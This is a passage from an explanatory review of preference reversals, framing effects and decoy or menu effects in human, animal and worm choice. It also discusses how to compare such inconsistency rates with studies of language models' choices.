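Some market settings make reversals less common. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people value bets in an auction in which the price fell step by step. At each price, a seller could decide whether she would rather have the bet or the money, without having to come up with a price herself. This turns pricing into a series of choices, which may partly explain why reversals became less common.

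Repetition and feedback can also change the direction of reversals. In some experiments that Braga cites, standard and opposite reversals became about equally common after people had priced bets repeatedly and seen the results. People still contradicted themselves, but the bias towards the long shot had gone, and random error could plausibly explain the remaining reversals. The reversal rate among experienced traders may therefore measure something quite different from the rate among people pricing bets for the first time.

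Neither the human experiments nor Ford and colleagues' test of models shows whether language models have the same asymmetry, since the latter didn't compare choices and prices for the same bets. To test this, researchers could give a model the same pairs used with people and ask for the same kind of price. They would need to report how often the model chose each bet and how often it priced each one higher, as well as the two conditional rates. Without the overall rates, a model that usually preferred long shots and occasionally chose the safer bet by chance could appear to have the human bias.

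## Changes of choice when the same options are described differently

In a framing effect, the task stays the same and only the wording changes, so description invariance requires the same choice both times. A difference between tasks can't explain the inconsistency, as it might when someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other.

The best-known test is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that a disease was likely to kill 600 people in the United States, and chose between two programs for fighting it. Two groups read different descriptions of the programs:

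| Version | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% |

The two sure programs have the same outcome, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. The two gambles are also equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman explain the change in people's choices with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which favors the sure program, while 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favors the gamble.

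### What two groups can reveal about one person

Nobody in this experiment saw both versions, so the 50-point gap is only a minimum estimate of the share of people who would choose differently if they answered both, with neither answer influencing the other.

Suppose the two groups were alike. At most 22% of people can take the sure program in both versions, because only 22% take it in the second. So at least 50% (72 − 22) must take the sure program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. The share can't be more than 72%, since only 72% take the sure program in the first version. The two extremes look like this:

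| Choice for lives saved | Choice for deaths | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure program | Gamble | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble | Sure program | 0% | 22% |
| Sure program | Sure program | 22% | 0% |
| Gamble | Gamble | 28% | 6% |
| **All who choose inconsistently** | | **50%** | **94%** |

If everyone took the sure program with a probability of 72% in one version and 22% in the other, independently, the first row would be 56%. In that case the wording would sway everybody a little, whereas in the "fewest changes" column it decides the answer for half of people and does nothing to the rest. The group results are the same either way. (With groups of this size, the gap itself could also be off by about ten points in either direction.)

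Published work sometimes treats the gap between the two percentages as the share of people who would change their answer. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, imagines an action that 90% of people judge right under one description and 20% under another, and infers that 70% of people would have judged differently under the other description. But 70% is the minimum, which assumes that nobody would switch in the opposite direction, and the true figure could be as high as 90%. She also discusses an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which 88% of people judged it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger when they read about the stranger first, and 66% when they read about the friend first. She infers a 22% chance that the order determined someone's judgment, but up to 46% of people could have judged differently in the other order.

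McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, criticize experiments that show each version to a separate group, because this method hides differences between people and a gap between groups can be mistaken for one person's chance of changing their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, also argue that such experiments can't accurately measure the extent of moral framing effects. To find out how many people contradict themselves, an experimenter has to show both versions to the same people.

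### When the same people see both versions

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, did this with 292 Princeton undergraduates. The two versions of the disease problem came about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between and new names for the programs, and the order varied from student to student. In a second problem, students voted for one of two political candidates, and the versions differed in which candidate stood for the status quo. (LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that this changes slightly more than the description.)

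| | Disease problem | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice both times | 72% | 62% |
| Changed in the predicted direction | 21% | 22% |
| Changed in the opposite direction | 7% | 16% |
| Gap between versions, first answers only | 32 points | 16 points |
| Gap between versions, all answers | 14 points | 5 points |

LeBoeuf and Shafir note that earlier studies by Frisch (1993) and by Stanovich and West (1998) found similar proportions on the disease problem.

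The 21% is far below the minimum of 50% in the original experiment, partly because the wording had less effect on these students. In their first answers, 75% chose the sure program when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 43% when they were described as deaths, a gap of 32 points. That smaller gap can't be the whole explanation. If the students had answered each version afresh, at least 32% would have changed their choice, but only 28% changed in either direction.

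The students evidently didn't answer the second version independently of the first. The gap was 32 points on first answers and 14 points overall, so it must have been about −4 points on second answers, which means the second wording had almost no effect in the predicted direction. Many students probably recognized the problem and repeated their first choice, which the first wording had already influenced. The within-person rate is therefore a good measure of how often people contradict themselves, but not of how much the wording influences them.

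LeBoeuf and Shafir's results for more and less reflective students support this reading. They split the students by their scores on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. On the disease problem, 79% of the high scorers and 65% of the low scorers were consistent, but the wording influenced the two groups' first answers equally. In a separate experiment with 365 students and seven problems, asking students to give reasons didn't reliably reduce the effect of wording either.

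The same distinction may explain why two findings about cognitive ability appear to conflict. Stanovich and West (1998) found that people who chose consistently across the two versions had greater cognitive ability. Yet *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) lists framing effects among the biases that are uncorrelated with it. Both could be true if ability helps people notice that they have seen a problem before, but doesn't reduce the effect of the wording on their first answer. A language model in a fresh session hasn't seen the other version, so people's first answers are the closer comparison.

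### Separating the wording from plain switching

On the disease problem, 28% of students chose inconsistently. That rate alone isn't evidence of framing, because people also switched on 10% to 31% of repeated lottery choices when the wording stayed the same. The evidence for framing is that 21% of students changed in one direction and 7% in the other. Random switching should have produced about 14% in each direction, because half the students saw each version first.

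We can roughly estimate how many people changed at random and how many changed because of the wording if we treat all opposite changes as random and assume that equally many random changes went the predicted way. By this estimate, 14% of people changed at random on the disease problem and another 14% because of the wording. On the candidates problem, about 33% changed at random and only 5% because of the wording. These estimates may understate the effect of the wording, since a strong effect would also prevent some random changes in the opposite direction.

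A direct comparison would need people who saw the same version twice, with the same delay. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, made a comparison of this kind for moral judgment. They asked people about the same sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others, three times at intervals of six to eight days. People changed some of their ratings. According to a summary of the study, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), changes between the first two rounds tended not to last until the third, which looks more like random variation than like people changing their minds after further thought.

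Across LeBoeuf and Shafir's two problems, 57% of students contradicted themselves at least once, but only 9% did so on both. If inconsistency on one problem were unrelated to inconsistency on the other, about 11% would have contradicted themselves on both. These results give no sign that a small group of people easily swayed by wording made most of the changes, though two problems are too few to rule that out.

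### The size of the effect across studies

Researchers who combine many studies usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. For a choice between two options, a d of 0.6 roughly means that 36% of one group and 64% of the other choose the same option.

The size of the effect depends on the kind of framing. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth distinguished three types in 1998. Risky-choice framing involves a choice between a sure option and a gamble, as in the disease problem. Attribute framing changes how a single feature is described, such as calling ground beef 80% lean or 20% fat. In goal framing, a message presents either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it, as a leaflet on cancer screening might.

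Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, mostly of risky choices, covered more than 100 studies and about 30,000 people. He and Steiger extended it in 2018 and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem in many laboratories and pooled all the results, so publication bias couldn't inflate the average. Im and Chen analyzed answers from over 100,000 people in 49 countries. There is less evidence on attribute framing. Dolgopolova and colleagues combined 25 studies of how people respond to descriptions of food. For goal framing, O'Keefe and Jensen reviewed studies of persuasive messages.

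| Kind of framing | Analysis | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky choice | Kühberger, 1998 | 0.31 |
| Mostly risky choice | Steiger and Kühberger, 2018, corrected for publication bias | 0.52 |
| Risky choice, disease problem | Many Labs, 2014 | 0.60 |
| Risky choice, disease problem | Im and Chen, 2022 | 0.61 (a similar measure, Cohen's h) |
| Attribute, food | Dolgopolova and colleagues, 2021 | 0.47 (0.82 for attitudes, 0.05 for intentions) |
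| Goal | O'Keefe and Jensen, 2008 and 2009 | About 0.10 |

The disease problem clearly replicates, but Tversky and Kahneman's 50-point gap was unusually large. In 1999, Kühberger and two colleagues combined more than 40 studies of similar problems and found that 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues varied the problem's topic, numbers, probabilities and layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points.

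A smaller gap says even less about individuals. With 63% and 41%, anywhere from 22% to 96% of people could choose inconsistently.

McDonald and colleagues' estimate for moral judgments is harder to interpret. They combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of 0.50 when different people saw each version. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and adding 93 hypothetical results to make up for this lowered the estimate to 0.22.

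That correction probably goes too far. Nearly half of their effect sizes came from the original disease problem, for which Many Labs found 0.60 without publication bias. For the overall average to be 0.22, the other scenarios would need to show a slightly reversed effect on average. McDonald and colleagues also report 0.67 for experiments in which the same people saw both versions. That figure is on a different scale, because it divides the average change by how much the changes vary from person to person, so it doesn't show that framing affects people more in such experiments.

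### Whether the versions are equivalent

Choosing differently between two versions of a problem is inconsistent only if the versions mean the same thing, and several psychologists doubt that they do. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, just as someone with three children can truthfully say she has two. On this reading, the sure program saves between 200 and 600 people, which is at least as good as the gamble's average of 200. "400 people will die" likewise means that between 400 and 600 will die, which is no better than the gamble's average of 400 deaths and probably worse. Someone who chooses the sure program in the first version and the gamble in the second would therefore be choosing sensibly both times.

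Mandel tested this idea in 2014. The framing effect vanished when he added "exactly" to the numbers and came back when he added "at least" instead. Most people also said they read the numbers in the ordinary version as minimums.

Kühberger had earlier found that the effect disappears if the description of the sure program says both that 200 people will be saved and that 400 will not. This fits the "at least" reading, because the two numbers account for all 600 people, so "200 saved" can't mean more than 200. But it also fits fuzzy-trace theory, in which people reduce the numbers to their gist. Saving some people sounds better than saving some or none, and some people dying sounds worse than some or none dying. Once the description of the sure program mentions both survivors and deaths, its gist no longer favors either choice.

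The effect also disappears if the sure program stays as it was and the description of the gamble leaves out the two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved. Fuzzy-trace theory explains this easily, since both programs now just save some people. The "at least" reading can explain it only if people assume that the gamble, too, might save more people than stated. Small changes in wording can therefore remove the effect, so an experimenter who tidies up the problem before giving it to a language model has no human rate to compare with the model's.

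Wording can also carry information when the numbers are exact. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that people are more likely to call a cup half full if it used to be empty, so a listener who hears "half full" can reasonably guess that someone has been filling it. Sher and McKenzie argue that people draw similar inferences from framing problems. An official may choose to say how many people a program will save because the number is higher than she expected, which gives a listener some reason to favor the program. This objection wouldn't apply if people knew that a coin flip had decided the wording.

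McDonald and colleagues reply that critics have to make this case problem by problem, and that people would still be unreliable if their choices changed between truly equivalent wordings. Some framing problems are harder to explain away. In one problem from LeBoeuf and Shafir, people chose between ending up with $400 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $300 or $500. It would be odd to read the fixed payment as a minimum, yet 28% took the gamble when the starting sum made these outcomes look like gains, and 57% did when it made them look like losses.

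The clearest case is a pair of decisions that Tversky and Kahneman gave to 150 people. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect, but only 3% made them.

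When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and showed the two combinations to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. Since nobody in this second group took the worse combination, the upper and lower bounds on the share of people who would choose inconsistently are the same, and the best estimate is 73%. These people seem to have treated the two decisions separately instead of adding up the results, so their inconsistency comes from skipping the arithmetic rather than from ambiguous wording.

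## Changes of choice when an option is added to the menu

Framing experiments reword the same options, but an experimenter can also keep the wording and add an option. Suppose a shop sells two beers, one at $1.80 a six-pack with a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and one at $2.60 with a rating of 70. If the owner adds a third beer, some customers may buy it, but the price and quality of the first two stay the same.

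This is the idea behind the two requirements on menus, independence of irrelevant alternatives and regularity. Independence keeps the odds between two options the same on every menu, as in Luce's 1959 model of choice. The model gives each option a strength v, and the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = v(A) / (total strength of all the options on the menu)

The odds of choosing A over B are therefore always v(A)/v(B). If the first two beers each have a strength of 1, adding a third with a strength of 0.5 lowers the chance of choosing each of the first two from 50% to 40%, so the odds between them remain even.

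Regularity is weaker than independence, because it only rules out a rise in an existing option's share. It would also allow the first two beers to end up with 50% and 30%. Random utility models satisfy regularity as long as the values and the noise don't depend on the menu, because an option with the highest total of three still has the highest total when one of the others is removed. Mixtures of rankings satisfy it for the same reason. A clear violation of regularity therefore rules out far more theories than a violation of independence.

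Independence can also fail in a group whose members are all consistent. Suppose half the customers always buy the cheapest beer and half always buy the best. If the owner adds a beer rated 71, now the highest rating, the second half all switch to it. The original two beers used to sell equally, but now only the cheapest one sells. Regularity can't fail in this way, because if adding an option makes no individual more likely to choose an existing one, it can't make the group more likely to either.

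### Three ways a third beer can matter

The table shows three effects that psychologists have described, using invented shares for 100 customers who split evenly between the original two beers.

| Third beer | Price and quality | Buy the $1.80 beer | Buy the $2.60 beer | Buy the third | Effect | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 | 50 | | | |
| A worse version of the cheap beer | $1.80, 40 | 59 | 39 | 2 | Attraction | Regularity and independence |
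| A dearer, better beer | $3.40, 90 | 34 | 46 | 20 | Compromise | Independence |
| A near-copy of the $2.60 beer | $2.65, 71 | 48 | 27 | 25 | Similarity | Independence |

In the attraction effect, the new beer is a decoy that costs the same as the $1.80 beer but is of lower quality. The $1.80 beer therefore dominates it, but the $2.60 beer doesn't, because it costs more. Hardly anyone buys the decoy, yet adding it leads more customers to choose the $1.80 beer. In the compromise effect, the $2.60 beer becomes the middle option and gains on the cheap one. If its share rose above 50, regularity would fail too. In the similarity effect, the new beer takes most of its customers from the beer it resembles. Adding a similar beer therefore lowers an option's share if the new beer is a serious rival and raises it if the new beer is plainly worse.

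### The original experiment

In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, suspected that regularity had held up because earlier experimenters had left out dominated options. They asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. The two beers above come from this experiment.

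In 18 of 24 comparisons, adding a decoy raised the share of choices going to the option that dominated it, by an average of 9.2 points. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions.

The size of the effect depended on how the decoy compared with the target. When the target was the cheap beer, a decoy could match its price but have lower quality, match its quality but cost more, or be worse on both. Across all the products, these three kinds of decoy raised the target's share by 13, 4 and 8 points respectively. A beer decoy rated 30 for quality worked no better than one rated 40. This counts against one possible explanation, that the decoy widens the range of quality and so makes the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller, because a rating of 30 would widen the range further. Another possible explanation is that people compare options in pairs. The target easily beats the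 decoy, but the choice between the target and its competitor is hard, so someone who wants a simple decision may settle on the target.

These are only differences between groups. To test individuals, Huber and colleagues had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later with the decoys removed:

| Choice from two options | Chose target from three | Chose competitor from three | Chose decoy from three |
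|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 242 | 40 | 8 |
| Competitor | 69 | 190 | 3 |

Excluding the 11 cases in which a student chose the decoy, students changed their answer in 109 of 541 cases, or 20%. People switch at least that often on many repeated lottery choices where the menu stays the same. The evidence for the attraction effect is that students chose the target more often when the decoy was present. In 13% of cases the student chose the target only with the decoy on the menu, and in 7% only without it. By the same rough estimate as for the disease problem, about 15% of choices changed at random and about 5% because of the decoy.

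The 5% may be too low, because some students probably remembered their first answers and repeated them. It is also less certain than it looks, because the significance test treated the 109 changes as independent even though each student contributed up to six choices.

### Real drinks and pictures

For three decades, most experiments on the attraction effect described products with numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number. The samples ranged from 68 to 681 people. None found an attraction effect.

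They then changed only how they presented the options. In two studies with gambles, they showed the chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In a study with televisions, they showed picture quality either as a rating or as a photograph.

| Options | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
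| Gambles, first study | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second study | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, second study | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Numbers | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photographs | 53% | 35% |

Without a decoy, changing the format moved the target's share by 10 to 20 percentage points, about as much as adding the decoy did among people who saw numbers.

One explanation Frederick and colleagues consider is that people compare rates of exchange. Suppose three cars offer 25 miles per gallon for $25,000, 35 for $35,000 and 36 for $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, and moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, which makes the second look like a bargain. People can't calculate these rates from a photograph. But even when people estimated the numbers themselves before choosing, the decoy had no effect with gambles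 and only a small one with televisions (34% to 41%).

In the television study, the decoy seemed to push people away from the target when they saw photographs. The same thing happened with soft drinks, where adding a watery grape drink cut the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect, but neither result was significant at the 5% level. When they repeated the television study online with 4,033 people, they again found an attraction effect with numbers but no repulsion effect with pictures. The evidence that decoys have no effect in these settings is much stronger than the evidence that they push people away from the target.

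Yang and Lynn also questioned the effect's robustness in 2014. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that it depends on conditions that some of the failed replications didn't meet. For example, people have to notice that the target dominates the decoy, and they can't already have a strong favorite. Some of the results fit this reply. In the second gamble study, the decoy had the same 28% chance of winning as the target but a smaller prize. The equal chances are obvious when given as numbers, but less so when shown as two shaded wheels. In the online television study, many people chose the decoy, so they either didn't notice that the target dominated it or weren't paying attention. But if the effect needs such favorable conditions, it can't be a general feature of how people shop.

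When a language model receives its options as numbers in text, the right human benchmark is the rate from experiments that also presented options as numbers, not from those in which people tasted drinks or looked at photographs.

### Animals and slime molds

Other species show attraction effects too. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* lists reports of them in starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees, dogs and even slime molds, which have no neurons. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes honeybees that made intransitive, or cyclic, choices among artificial flowers, where the taller flowers held stronger sugar solution.

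Experiments with animals have a weakness that those with people don't. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that an experimenter can tell people what the options are, but has to let animals learn about them by experience. Animals trained on different menus may end up in different physical states, for instance because one menu provides more food. A bird that chooses differently because it is hungrier isn't being inconsistent.

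This objection is weaker for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons that crawls towards certain smells without training. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) tested genetically identical worms that had all gone without food for about an hour. The researchers put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish, with two options at its edges, and counted how many went to each. The 28 options, tested in pairs, were seven substances at several doses and a plain buffer.

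The worms were mostly consistent. In more than 85% of pairs, they preferred the option that had attracted them more strongly when each was tested against the buffer. Of 243 triples of different substances with statistically clear results, about 3% formed a cycle. Iwanir and colleagues then adjusted the doses and found three odors that reliably produced one. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The few worms that first chose trimethylthiazole over diacetyl tended to choose diacetyl when retested, which suggests that the cycle didn't come from combining worms with different rankings.

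The cycle arose because one odor changed the worms' response to another. With a moderate amount of diacetyl in the air, worms crawled away from trimethylthiazole instead of towards it, but trimethylthiazole in the air didn't make diacetyl less attractive. Recordings from the worms' sensory neurons suggested that a pair called AWA, which responds to both odors, was involved. Mutant worms that lacked the diacetyl receptor on these neurons stayed attracted to trimethylthiazole even with diacetyl in the air. The cycle therefore seems to begin largely in one type of sensory neuron.

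Iwanir and colleagues also tested whether a third odor would change the worms' choices. When the third option was the buffer, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When it was trimethylthiazole, about twice as many chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol, although only about 10% chose trimethylthiazole. Adding trimethylthiazole to a dish with only the other two odors also raised diacetyl's share to more than half, which violates regularity. The researchers had predicted this because trimethylthiazole weakens worms' attraction to isoamyl alcohol but not to diacetyl. They traced the cycle to particular neurons but did not do the same for this result.

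Worms and business students both violate regularity, so a violation doesn't show how intelligent a chooser is. The violations also needn't have the same cause. Comparing prices and quality ratings, as a student does, is very different from having neurons respond to two odors at once, as a worm does, and Iwanir and colleagues warn that irrational choices in mammals may come from interactions between brain regions. The experiments also can't show whether simpler creatures are less consistent. Iwanir and colleagues picked odors and doses that would produce a violation, just as Huber and colleagues picked decoys, so the size of each effect depends on the experimenter's skill as well as on the chooser.

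### Added options in language models

A language model's sampling step follows Luce's formula exactly. The model gives each token a score, and at a temperature of 1 the token's strength is e raised to that score. If the scores stayed the same, adding an option would not change the odds between two others. But the model computes the scores from a prompt that includes the options, so adding one can change the scores of the others.

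Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how much adding an option changes models' choices between the existing ones. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and then added a third with a lower return and more risk than either. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and none is among today's strongest. If adding the third portfolio multiplies or divides the odds between the first two by a factor r, the index of independence is 2/(1 + r), so a score of 1 means no change. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a change in the odds of about 17%, to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, equivalent to a fifteenfold change. Across the models as a whole, independence was the weakest result apart from a strong bias towards one position when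 the two portfolios were identical. Transitivity scores were between 0.857 and 1.

A fifteenfold change in the odds could move a model from choosing a portfolio 50% of the time to 94%, or from 99% to 99.9%. Gemma's scores responded most strongly to differences in return and risk, and Llama 3.1 8B's responded least, so part of the gap between the two models may reflect that difference in sensitivity. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings of the portfolios were fairly stable and that only the strength of preference changed, which affects choices mainly when two options are close. The study had no human participants, and because both original portfolios dominated the third, it can't detect an attraction effect, which requires a decoy that only one of them dominates.

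Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, tested four small open models on film recommendations and found a similar contrast:

| Requirement | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% |
| Sen's alpha: an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from a smaller one that contains it | 37–65% |
| Sen's beta: if two options tie for best on a small menu, adding options never leaves just one of them among the best | 4–6% |

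Different chance levels partly explain the contrast. Someone who chooses at random produces a cycle on 25% of triples. If she picks a film from a longer list and then chooses at random between that film and one other, she violates Sen's alpha 50% of the time, and more often if the smaller menu has more than two films. A rate of 37% to 65% is still high, since it is close to what random choice would produce. Upadhyay built the scenarios from a public dataset of people's film ratings, but ratings of single films aren't choices from menus, so they provide no human rate for comparison.

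Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, separated the effect of the menu from noise more carefully. They made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The task was to label short texts, such as bank customers' questions, so each item had a right answer. The researchers first offered the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. They ran every menu twice to measure how much the answers varied when the menu stayed the same.

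Every kind of added label changed the odds between the first two labels by more than the noise, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. On the banking questions, Jev's top answer changed in 5% to 6% of cases when the added label was an ordinary one and in 15% when it paraphrased the wrong label. Some of these changes were noise, because identical calls often gave slightly different probabilities.

The paraphrase also allowed a test of Luce's formula. On items where both labels were plausible, Jev gave the right label an average probability of 65.6% before the paraphrase was added. If the paraphrase were as strong as the wrong label it restated, Luce's formula would predict a fall to about 49%. The probability fell only to 64.0%, because the paraphrase took nearly all its probability from the wrong label. This is a similarity effect, like the commuter splitting her bus trips between a red bus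 and a blue one.

Rajput and colleagues also report that adding labels similar to the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability, which they treat as evidence against an attraction effect. But a label that is only similar to another isn't a dominated decoy, and people also show similarity effects with such options.

Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on two small models for comparison. One scored each option separately, and its odds moved by 1% to 3%. The other read all the options in one prompt, and its odds typically changed by a factor of two to three. How much the menu affects a model's choices can therefore depend on how a developer asks for the answer. When they asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the effect of the menu almost vanished, but accuracy fell by 8.7 points. No people labeled the same texts from the same menus, so there is no human rate for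 comparison here either.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites Itzhak and colleagues' demonstration of the attraction effect in models trained to follow instructions, and calls it consistent with shifts of 20% to 30% in people. Frederick and colleagues found shifts that large with televisions described by numbers, but the average in the original experiment was 9 percentage points.

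A closer comparison with people would use the same menus for both. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a study of whether "digital twins", language models meant to predict how particular people would answer, can predict those people's choices among products. The researchers wrote new menus intended to produce attraction and compromise effects, so the menus couldn't have been in the models' training data. The direction of the changes matters as well as their number, because a model could change its choices as often as people do but move away from the target when a decoy is added.

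## Why a group can look more or less consistent than its members

A group can violate regularity only if at least one of its members does. But it can choose in a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking, and it can look consistent even when its members make many mistakes. Researchers often combine many separate answers from a language model before they count its cycles, so both effects matter when they compare the result with results from people.

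### Cycles that no member has

Suppose three friends rank three restaurants:

| Friend | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Three friends, Ana, Ben and Cleo, vote on restaurants A, B and C, two at a time. Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. The majority's choices therefore form a cycle, although no individual friend's choices do.

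Ramon Llull described this problem in the thirteenth century in work on church elections, and Condorcet formalized it in 1785, as Chawla and colleagues recount. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory can't describe many individuals' preferences even approximately, because it requires transitivity. One person can face the same problem as the three friends if she compares restaurants on price, food and distance and picks whichever wins on two of the three. The adviser with three classrooms also has these three rankings, but she uses only one at a time.

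Majority preferences form a cycle only when opinions are balanced in a particular way. If three people each draw a ranking of three options at random, the majority forms a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. For a very large group, the figure is about 9%. That is close to the 11% of triples on which Regenwetter and colleagues' students cycled, but here every member's choices are consistent.

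### Majorities that hide mistakes

Suppose one person ranks A above B above C and gives the wrong answer 30% of the time on every pair. If she answers each pair once, her cycle rate is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. If an experimenter asks about each pair 11 times and counts the more common answer, that answer is wrong only when she makes at least six mistakes. This happens 7.8% of the time, so her cycle rate falls to 7.2%.

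| Answers per pair | Majority is wrong | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 2.6% |

She hasn't become any more consistent, since she still changes her answer on 42% of repeats whichever row of the table the experimenter reports. The arithmetic is the same for 11 people who share her ranking and each answer every pair once.

Majority voting can also hide members' cyclic preferences. Suppose 60 people rank A above B above C, and the other 40 prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group chooses A over B unanimously, B over C unanimously, and A over C by 60 to 40. Its choices fit a single ranking, although 40% of its members have cyclic preferences.

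### Twenty answers for every pair

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, all since superseded, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order, at a temperature of 1, and combined the 20 answers into one percentage. They then sampled triples of outcomes and computed the probability of a cycle. This probability fell as models scored higher on a test of general knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

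The paper's description fits two ways of getting from percentages to a cycle rate, which have different implications for single answers. The researchers may have treated the more common answer to each pair as the model's preference, which would have removed most of the random error before they looked for cycles. Someone who errs on 25% of single answers gives cyclic answers on about 19% of triples, but on only 0.9% if the majority of 20 answers settles each pair and ties are split evenly. Alternatively, the researchers may have calculated how often answers drawn from the percentages would form a cycle. The rate would then still include the random error, and a rate below 1% would be much more impressive.

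In a later version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tested a coin flipper with the same procedure. It scored −0.484 on their logarithmic scale for cycles, while GPT-4o scored −1.61. If the logarithms are base 10, those scores correspond to 33% and 2.5%. Coin flips should produce cycles in 25% of triples, so the scale may not be a plain count, and comparing these figures with human cycle rates is risky.

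In that version, about 90% of GPT-4o's answers on the average pair favored the same option. Two of its answers to the same question would therefore differ 10% to 18% of the time, depending on whether the disagreements were concentrated on a few pairs. People switched on 10% to 31% of repeated lottery choices. The questions were very different, and Mazeika and colleagues asked more often about outcomes that seemed close in value, which probably raises the model's rate. Still, GPT-4o's single answers look far less exceptional than its cycle score.

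How often choices cycle also depends on which outcomes are compared. Most people would easily rank a fall in poverty above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid strike, and people rarely cycle on easy choices (only 2.7% of triples in Regenwetter and colleagues' test with goods). No people answered Mazeika and colleagues' questions, so the human rate on them is unknown.

If a model answers "A" whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders turns its answers into an even split. GPT-4o answered this way when it chose between $3,000 and a car. When the sum was $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it took the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model answers "A" to express indifference when it has to choose, and they found that values fitted to the averaged answers predicted a model's other choices better. But a bias towards "A" strong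 enough to outweigh small differences in value would produce the same pattern and the same improvement in prediction.

An experimenter could get almost any switching rate from the $3,000 question. Repeating it in the same order gives 0%, swapping the order each time gives 100%, and picking the order at random gives 50%.

Averages also don't show the effect of temperature. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the average values they estimated barely changed, with correlations above 0.99. Yet lowering the temperature to 0 stops a model from switching answers. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that a user who asks twice will get the same answer.

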